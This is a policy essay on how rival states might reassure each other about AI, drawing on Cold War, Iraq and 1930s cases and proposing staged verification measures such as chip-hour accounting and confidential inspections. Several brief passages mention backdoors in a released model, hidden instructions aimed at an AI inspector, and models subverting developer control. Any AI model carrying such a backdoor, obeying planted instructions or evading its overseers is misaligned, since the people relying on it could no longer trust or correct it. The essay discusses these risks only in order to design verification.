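After the Gulf War, a United Nations resolution of April 1991 required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and to let inspectors supervise their destruction. Iraq declared only some of them and, in the summer of 1991, secretly destroyed much of the rest, often without keeping records. It denied having made biological weapons until July 1995. It handed over a large store of documents only that August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

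Iraq did give up its weapons, but this could not reassure anyone because nobody outside the regime saw it happen. Its later claim that the weapons no longer existed was true, but a government with a hidden stockpile would have said the same.

UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002. Iraq then submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, destroyed missiles that flew farther than the UN allowed, and dug up the remains of old bombs to prove it had destroyed them in 1991. Washington and London treated the gaps in the records as evidence of concealed weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. In 2004, the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, and that Saddam had let doubts persist partly to deter Iran.

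The United States had good reason to be suspicious because Iraq had lied for years about the same weapons, although Saddam also had the reasons to fear inspections that Coe and Vaynman described. South Africa had also destroyed its weapons without foreign witnesses and shredded the files. But inspectors in South Africa could weigh the uranium, while Iraq had poured away its chemical and biological agents and could not show them to anyone.

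### When a hostile state seemed benign

A state can also trust a rival's assurances too much. In the 1930s British leaders had to decide whether Adolf Hitler wanted limited changes to Germany's borders or control of Europe. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain met him three times in September 1938 and came to believe he would keep his word. Hitler had assured him that he did not want the non-German parts of Czechoslovakia, but German troops occupied Prague in March 1939.

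Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote in July 1937 that he would doubt Germany's good intentions towards Britain if it broke the 1935 naval agreement, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British fleet's tonnage. Keeping the agreement was a weak signal of good intentions, because a hostile Germany also had little to lose by keeping it, since building up to the limit would have taken years. Hitler denounced the agreement in April 1939, six weeks after he had taken Prague.

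Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, read Hitler correctly in 1934 from his speeches, his writings and the militarisation of German society. Vansittart was already more suspicious of Germany than most of his colleagues. The kind of suspicion that Weinberger brought to Gorbachev therefore served Britain well when Vansittart applied it to Hitler. Whether scepticism is right depends on the rival, and a government must decide how sceptical to be before it knows which kind of rival it faces.

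Hitler was also more patient in offering assurances than some theory would predict. Yoder notes that in models of reassurance, the greediest states do not bother to look harmless because they prefer to take what they want at once. Hitler wanted a great deal, but he waited while Germany rearmed, and so for several years he behaved more like a moderately greedy state.

### Why hawks discount what theory counts

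Yarhi-Milo compared two theories of how governments should judge a rival with a third of her own. Under the *capabilities thesis*, they look at the size and growth of its forces. Under the *behaviour thesis*, they look at acts that involve sacrifice, such as leaving a foreign war or accepting a binding treaty. Under her *selective attention thesis*, leaders notice what fits their expectations and what is vivid, such as a face-to-face meeting, while intelligence agencies rely on what they measure best, usually weapons.

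She tested the three theses on the Reagan years, Jimmy Carter's presidency and Britain before the Second World War, and her own fitted best. Hawkish officials were quicker than others to see a rival's aggressive acts as meaningful and slower to see its concessions that way. In Carter's administration, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, read early Soviet interventions in Africa as proof of expansionism. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought the Soviets were only taking opportunities, and he kept that view after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Some costly signals did change minds, but officials rarely agreed on which acts were costly enough to count.

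In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) looked for the same pattern among ordinary Americans. They ran two survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted inspections and limits on its uranium enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The people most likely to revise their beliefs after a costly signal were those who needed reassurance least, while people who already distrusted Iran tended to dismiss the signal. The signal therefore pushed opinion further apart. The deal divided Americans along party lines, so some respondents may have been answering as Republicans or Democrats rather than judging Iran. Secret disclosures to a handful of officials might provoke less of this partisan response.

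Opinions can also move apart without bias. Suppose a benign state would always make a certain concession and a hostile one would make it half the time. By Bayes' rule, each concession doubles the odds that the state is benign. After one concession, an observer who begins at 50 per cent moves to 67 and one who begins at 10 per cent moves to 18, so the gap between them widens although both reasoned correctly. With enough further concessions, it shrinks towards zero. A hawk who also starts at 10 per cent but thinks that 95 in 100 hostile states would make each concession as a trick moves only to about 10.5 per cent after the first.

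| Concessions seen | Moderate, starting at 50% | Sceptic who accepts the same odds | Hawk who suspects a trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 67% | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 80% | 31% | 11% |
| 4 | 94% | 64% | 12% |
| 6 | 98% | 88% | 13% |

The sceptic comes to think the state is probably benign after four concessions, while the hawk would need 43. They differ in what they think a hostile state would do, which nobody can observe directly. Weinberger and the intelligence agencies resemble the hawk. They did not deny that Gorbachev had made concessions, but thought a hostile Soviet leader would have made them too.

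Yarhi-Milo points out that two unbiased observers with the same starting beliefs and the same uncertainty should respond alike to the same costly signal. If they do not, at least one is judging the signal by something other than its cost. Yoder and Haynes's players responded differently to the same signal even though they all knew the payoffs.

Gorbachev's announcement of December 1988 was just the kind of large withdrawal that failed to impress Kim's American respondents.

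Governments also judge their rivals in committees, which may make first impressions harder to shift. In a large experiment on how people judge an adversary's willingness to fight, Kertzer and his co-authors found that groups began with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less after receiving new information. The experiment tested responses to threats, so it is only indirect evidence of how a committee would treat a reassuring act.

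A government can ask the rival's sceptics beforehand what would change their minds. Reagan in effect told Gorbachev what would change his mind by publicly asking him to leave Afghanistan, release dissidents and allow more religious freedom. Gorbachev did several of these things, and Reagan gave him credit for listening. The danger, as Henderson's naval test shows, is that a hostile state that knows the test can pass it for as long as doing so requires little sacrifice.

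### What carries over to AI

The people who would judge an opening of AI systems are likely to divide much as they did in the 1980s. Technical agencies will judge by what they can measure, and American reports on Chinese models have so far dealt mostly with the models' capabilities and safety. Presidents will rely more on their impressions of each other. Trump and Xi's embrace in Shenzhen could change what each believes about the other without teaching either anything about the other's AI, much as Chamberlain came to trust Hitler after meeting him in 1938. If real concessions followed, the embrace might instead help them take effect, as Reagan's friendship with Gorbachev did.

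Officials could also explain away openness about AI, as they once did Soviet concessions. An American who believes Beijing uses open models to make other countries dependent will see each new release as confirmation. A Chinese official who believes Washington wants to keep its lead could see an invitation to an American data centre as an attempt to get inside Chinese ones in return, much as Khrushchev saw Open Skies as an attempt to inspect Soviet territory.

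The physical evidence that settled some of these cases is largely missing for AI. Inspectors could watch the Soviet Union destroy a missile and know that the missile was gone. South Africa's uranium could be in only one place at a time, so inspectors could compare the amount produced with the amount present. A government that deletes a model may have kept a copy on a few storage drives, and even perfect training records would not show how many copies exist. If it announced that it had destroyed a dangerous system, its rival would be in roughly the position the United States was in with Iraq, asked to believe in destruction it had not seen and could not check.

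Restraint with AI is also quicker to undo. Six tank divisions would need weeks to return to East Germany, in view of satellites, whereas a ministry could reconnect an AI system to an air-defence network in an afternoon without satellites detecting it. The chips that run such systems are more like tanks, since a government can move them abroad or destroy them in front of witnesses. Giving up chips would therefore resemble Gorbachev's troop cuts more closely than deleting a model would, but it would also sacrifice much more civilian use than those cuts did.

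None of these states was about to gain a decisive advantage over the rival it was trying to reassure. Gorbachev's Soviet Union was falling behind, South Africa and Iraq were far weaker than the powers that doubted them, and Hitler's Germany was still catching up. The United States came closest in 1955, when it had roughly ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and its offer failed at once.

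### A small and selected set of cases

Four episodes and one counter-example cannot support a rule, and they are not a random sample. They are famous because something dramatic followed, and the facts are known largely because governments fell. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, South Africa changed governments in 1994, and an occupying army searched Iraq. Such a list would probably leave out a state that fooled its rivals and survived, or a modest opening that worked so well that nobody wrote about it.

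There is far more evidence about how Washington might read a Chinese opening than about how Beijing might read an American one. Yarhi-Milo studied only Western democracies judging authoritarian states, because the archives of authoritarian states hold too little evidence of what their leaders thought. Among the cases here, only Open Skies involves an authoritarian government deciding whether to believe a democratic one.

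## How a state could open its AI systems in steps

A government that wants to reassure a rival without revealing too much can open its AI systems in steps, taking each one only after seeing the result of the last. The psychologist Charles Osgood designed the best-known plan of this kind during the Cold War. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he called it graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT.

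### Osgood's unilateral initiatives

Osgood thought Washington and Moscow already copied each other's hostile moves, so they might copy friendly ones too. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reported a talk in which he described an initiative as a peaceful act that "offers a template for equivalent activities on the other side". One of his examples was a two-way early-warning system, which would show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

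Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quoted six rules from his book. A state should announce each step publicly before taking it, present it as part of a policy of reducing tension, and invite the rival to respond. The steps should be sincere, cover fields such as science, trade and disarmament, and be hard to predict before the announcement. The state should take bigger risks only as the rival reciprocates, but it should keep taking steps for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing.

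President John F. Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production, and within ten days the two governments had agreed to install a hotline. Accounts differ on whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Matthew Bunn wrote in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, did not hear of GRIT until the 1980s and thought the president had planned nothing beyond the speech.

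The exchange stalled by the autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni gave several reasons, including West German objections and the approaching American election. The Soviets had also begun to offer initiatives of their own, and Washington had to respond or spoil the mood. Neither side had given up anything that closed off its future options, and a hostile Soviet Union could easily have spared some bombers, since missiles were taking over their role. The episode is good evidence that rivals reciprocate small steps, but weak evidence that either learned much about the other's intentions.

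Bunn summarises Osgood's advice as taking steps small and reversible enough to be safe, but large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. This resembles Kydd's rule that the first stake must be neither too small nor too large. Osgood and Kydd differ over reversibility, because a hostile state has less reason to avoid taking a step that it can later undo at no loss.

A government that opens its AI systems to a rival's experts can later stop admitting them, but it cannot make them forget what they have seen. Osgood's safeguard, reversing a step that the rival does not answer, is therefore weaker for AI than it was for a pause in nuclear testing. This is a reason to start by revealing things the rival could nearly find out for itself.

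### Five steps for AI

The plan below starts with documents and ends with a count of computing power across the whole country.

| Step | Benign state's loss | Hostile state's loss | What a clean result shows | What withdrawal suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish model specifications and test results | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, unless someone checks them later | The developer can write sensible rules | Very little |
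| Let the rival's evaluators test a deployed model | Some weak points | Some weak points | The public model behaves as described | Little, since companies change their services for many reasons |
| Test a restricted model jointly in a secure room | News of its real strength | The same, and perhaps the surprise value of one ability | What this model could do and refused to do that day | It may have a new ability to hide |
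| Show weights and training records at a neutral site | Some training methods | The same, and any record of training for an attack | How the developer built this one model | The next model may have a different purpose |
| Account for all large data centres, including military ones | The size and location of its military computing | The same, and any large secret programme | Little computing power is left for such a programme | A secret programme may have begun |

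The published documents get most of their value from the checks that follow. If a government announces all five steps at the start, it knows that experts at the neutral site will eventually compare the training records with the specification, so a hostile state would take a risk by publishing a false one. Announcing the whole plan breaks Osgood's rule about unpredictability, but the early steps would mean little without the announcement.

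In a joint test, evaluators from both states would agree on the tasks and run them on a machine that neither side could tamper with alone. A developer could bring encrypted weights to the neutral site and let the rival's experts rerun selected stretches of training, to check whether the declared data and methods produce the declared model. If a state had already deposited computing power abroad as a guarantee, the building that houses it might also serve as the neutral site.

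Early steps should raise a rival's trust only slightly. Suppose the rival starts by assigning a probability of 0.2 to the state being benign. Suppose also that benign states complete every step, while 95, 90, 70, 40 and 15 per cent of the remaining hostile states complete each step in turn. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to 0.21 after the documents, 0.23 after the test of the deployed model and 0.29 after the joint test. It reaches 0.51 after the visit to the neutral site and 0.87 once the state has accounted for its data centres. With the payoffs Yoder and Haynes used, a benign rival would not cooperate on anything important until after the visit to the neutral site.

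A hostile state could exploit this by completing the three steps that require little sacrifice, collecting whatever the rival offers in return, and then finding a reason to stop. The rival should therefore offer little in return for the early steps. It might match them with equivalent openings and postpone any cut in its forces. This slows the process for two benign states, which is a drawback if one of them expects a decisive advantage within a few years.

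Benign governments also withdraw, perhaps after an election or because the money has run out. Suppose the rival's trust is 0.5 and 10 per cent of benign states withdraw from any given step in a year. If 12 per cent of hostile states withdraw from testing of a deployed model, a withdrawal lowers trust only to 0.45. If 40 per cent withdraw from the account of data centres, because they have started something they cannot explain, a withdrawal lowers trust to 0.2. A government can avoid some false alarms by setting an end date for each step in advance, so that the rival learns nothing when access ends on time.

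### Counting chip-hours

Of the five steps, only the account of data centres addresses the hidden second programme. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings, because few companies can make advanced chips and developers can now spread training over many sites. Inspectors would find the chips, install cameras to make sure nobody moves them, and then check what the chips are doing.

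A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm declared work that used 6.9 million of them, 300,000 remain unexplained, far too few for a forbidden training run that needs 2 million. But if the state has 20 such data centres, each with the same remainder, 6 million chip-hours are unexplained, enough for three forbidden runs if the state can link the sites. Inspectors therefore have to add up the remainders across the country, because small errors at each site can add up to a large one.

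Inspectors also need outside help to find chips that a state never declared. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, describes how intelligence from member states led the International Atomic Energy Agency to demand a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production. Under the draft, the United States and China would each keep their own verification effort and receive everything the joint inspectors learned. A state that opens voluntarily could likewise expect its rival to keep gathering its own intelligence. The rival will compare what it sees on visits with what its spies report, and will trust the visits more if the two agree.

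### Which methods exist

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI computing, so a state would have to defeat several at once. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors could start visiting immediately but the vast majority of other methods need years of research first. The table combines estimates from both studies.

| Method | When it could start | What it leaves uncovered |
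|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | At once, given access | Sites that nobody declared |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | At once | Programmes with few, loyal staff |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |
| Limits on the data that can flow between groups of chips | After small changes to existing equipment | Running a finished model, which needs little data flow |
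| Devices attached to chips that monitor their work | Within two years for one design | Chips without the devices |
| Power meters, and reruns of selected work on trusted machines | After years of research | Work that a state has disguised to pass the rerun |
| Security features inside the chips | Some exist, but may not withstand a determined state | Flaws that a chip's supplier planted |

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate methods, including a group aimed at covert projects. But a hostile state needs only one gap that none of them covers. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the largest such gap. They limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for months, in order to leave smaller users alone. A short period of further training that prepares a civilian model for attacks would fall well below that threshold.

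Whistleblower programmes deserve more attention as signals. A government could pass a law letting its scientists confidentially report undeclared AI projects to a foreign inspectorate. A hostile government would risk its entire programme by doing this, while a benign one would lose little, provided the law covered nothing else. If each of 500 people on a secret project had a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one did. With 50 people the chance would be under 10 per cent, so the method weakens as AI systems replace human researchers. Many governments would also regard such reports as treason, and scientists in an authoritarian state might not trust the law to protect them.

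### Inspections that keep secrets

Some methods would let a state prove a fact about its AI without showing the evidence. Some chips already have secure areas that run only code both sides have approved and keep the data inside hidden from both. Two governments could load a model and a set of tests into such an area and receive only the score. They could also agree on questions in advance and allow only yes-or-no answers. A more ambitious proposal is an AI inspector that reads everything, reports only a verdict, and is then erased.

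An inspection that exposes no secrets can still signal benign intent if a hostile state would refuse it, even though a benign state gives up little by accepting.

Suppose being trusted is worth 6 to a state, whether benign or hostile, and an ordinary inspection reveals unrelated secrets worth 5. If inspectors find a hostile state's attack programme, that state loses a further 4 and is not trusted. A benign state therefore gains 1 by admitting the inspectors. A hostile state gains the same if it is sure its programme won't be found, but it refuses once the chance of discovery exceeds 10 per cent.

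If a confidential inspection cuts the loss of unrelated secrets from 5 to 1, the benign state gains 5 instead of 1. The hostile state also saves 4, so it refuses only if its chance of being caught exceeds 50 per cent. The confidential inspection can still separate the two types, but it has to be much better at finding hidden programmes. Confidentiality also matters when a benign state has more to protect. If the unrelated secrets were worth 8, it would refuse the ordinary inspection but accept the confidential one.

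Agreeing on the questions in advance makes hiding easier, because a hostile state can prepare for them. One remedy is to agree on a long list and draw from it at random on the day. If a hostile state would fail 10 questions out of 100 and the inspectors draw 10, they catch it 67 per cent of the time. If it has prepared for five of the questions it would have failed, the figure falls to 42 per cent, and by the numbers above it would take the risk. The list also cannot be too long. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so inspectors could use a clever set of questions to extract a secret that no single answer reveals.

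Negotiators of the 1987 missile treaty solved a similar problem with a detector that told missile types apart by the neutrons they emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that such instruments measure something physical, which experts on both sides can check against an objective standard. No comparable measurement can show whether an AI system is dangerous. Researchers studying how models work internally have not yet produced methods that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive. Confidential inspection is therefore most reliable for facts such as how many chips ran, for how long, and whether the inspected model is the one the state deploys.

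An AI inspector could in principle judge harder questions, but each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with it. Cohere Labs and the other companies that examined Alibaba's Qwen model could not rule out a back door even though they had its weights. The inspected state might also hide instructions to the inspector in its records. A sceptical official could not check a verdict given without evidence, so such a verdict would probably persuade mainly those who already half believed it.

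### Starting at home

A benign state that finds even the published tests or the joint session too risky can start with domestic choices that reveal something about its foreign aims and that a rival can do little to exploit.

In Kydd's game, a state's reward for cooperating in the first round depends on its rival's simultaneous move, whereas the reward for passing a domestic law depends mostly on what the state itself wants. Suppose a law gives legislators full access to military AI projects. A benign government gains 0.3 from it, because it wants to control its own agencies anyway, and a hostile government loses 0.3, because the law would expose its plans. With the payoffs used by Yoder and Haynes and a trust of 0.1, a rival's trust is worth only 0.2 on average to either type, which is too little to make up for the hostile government's loss. Only the benign government passes the law, and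 it does so whatever it thinks of its rival. If the gain and loss were ten times larger, the benign government would still pass the law and the hostile one would have even more reason not to. The step therefore has no maximum size, which removes the half of the Goldilocks problem that comes from the fear of exploitation.

Gorbachev began with domestic reforms, releasing the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986 and relaxing censorship, a year before he signed the missile treaty. Western governments could hardly exploit either act, and Secretary of State Shultz thought Sakharov's release had impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. The effect is hard to isolate because Gorbachev was making concessions on missiles in the same months.

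A domestic choice can reassure a foreign government even if it is illiberal. When Gamal Abdel Nasser cracked down on Egyptian communists in 1958, American officials began to repair relations with him. A choice is reassuring if a government with hostile aims would not have made it, but for AI that is often unclear. A government may regulate its AI companies strictly because it fears its own citizens, while one that leaves them alone for the sake of growth may have no hostile aims towards its neighbours.

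If 60 per cent of benign governments and 30 per cent of hostile ones would pass a given law, passing it raises a rival's trust from 0.1 to 0.18. That is still low, but it widens the range of workable first stakes in Kydd's game, from 0.20–0.25 to 0.36–0.57. An international step that was nearly impossible to get right is then still difficult, but less so.

Existing AI transparency laws barely cover governments. To comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and similar rules in the European Union, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks. A Chinese official can read it and learn how OpenAI handles biological or cyber risks. But California cannot bind the Pentagon, whose plans worry Beijing more. A federal law that covered military models and penalized officials who evaded it would be much harder for a hostile administration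 to accept.

### The evaluators inside AI companies

American companies have recently begun to admit outsiders on terms similar to the plan's later steps. In October 2026 Anthropic gave company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

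Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators therefore see the sensitive material and publish their reasoned conclusions. A state could use the same arrangement to reassure a rival without handing over its methods.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that they would receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and versions of models saved during training. Their stays are short, and Transluce has agreed to only six weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good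 Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the pilot gives them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

Foreign governments can already use what these evaluators publish. A report that embarrasses the host company would be especially credible in Beijing, because few people would suspect the company of staging it. Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Foreign readers need this information to judge how far to trust a report that finds no problems.

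A rival government would still find several things missing. The companies choose their evaluators, and Beijing has no say. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that one of Anthropic's evaluators, Accenture, already had a business partnership with it, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such ties. Beijing might also regard any American nonprofit as an arm of the US government. Apollo is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their developers' control, which would not reveal a government's intentions, because a government planning an attack would also want models that stay under control. As the companies have described them, these arrangements also don't cover what the armed forces do with a model after they buy it.

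The evaluators could not simply take on a foreign government as a second client. A company that suspected METR of reporting privately to Beijing would end METR's access, and American law might forbid the reports anyway. Public reports avoid that problem. A government can also bring in a foreign partner directly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), for example, describes Britain's AI Security Institute as a partner, alongside the American institute, in securing OpenAI's systems. Britain is a close ally, so this is weak evidence of whether an American company would accept a Chinese institute, or whether Washington would allow it.

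For the joint test of a restricted model, the two governments could adapt the terms that METR and Apollo negotiated. Each side would nominate half of the team, and perhaps a neutral country would supply the chair. Anthropic's lowest tier of access, under which evaluators carry out a narrow investigation and need approval to publish, would be easier for a company to grant, but it would let the host suppress a bad result. The rules on METR's redactions would work better, because a Chinese member who could publicly object to a redaction would have some protection against being used to endorse a model that the team had not properly examined.
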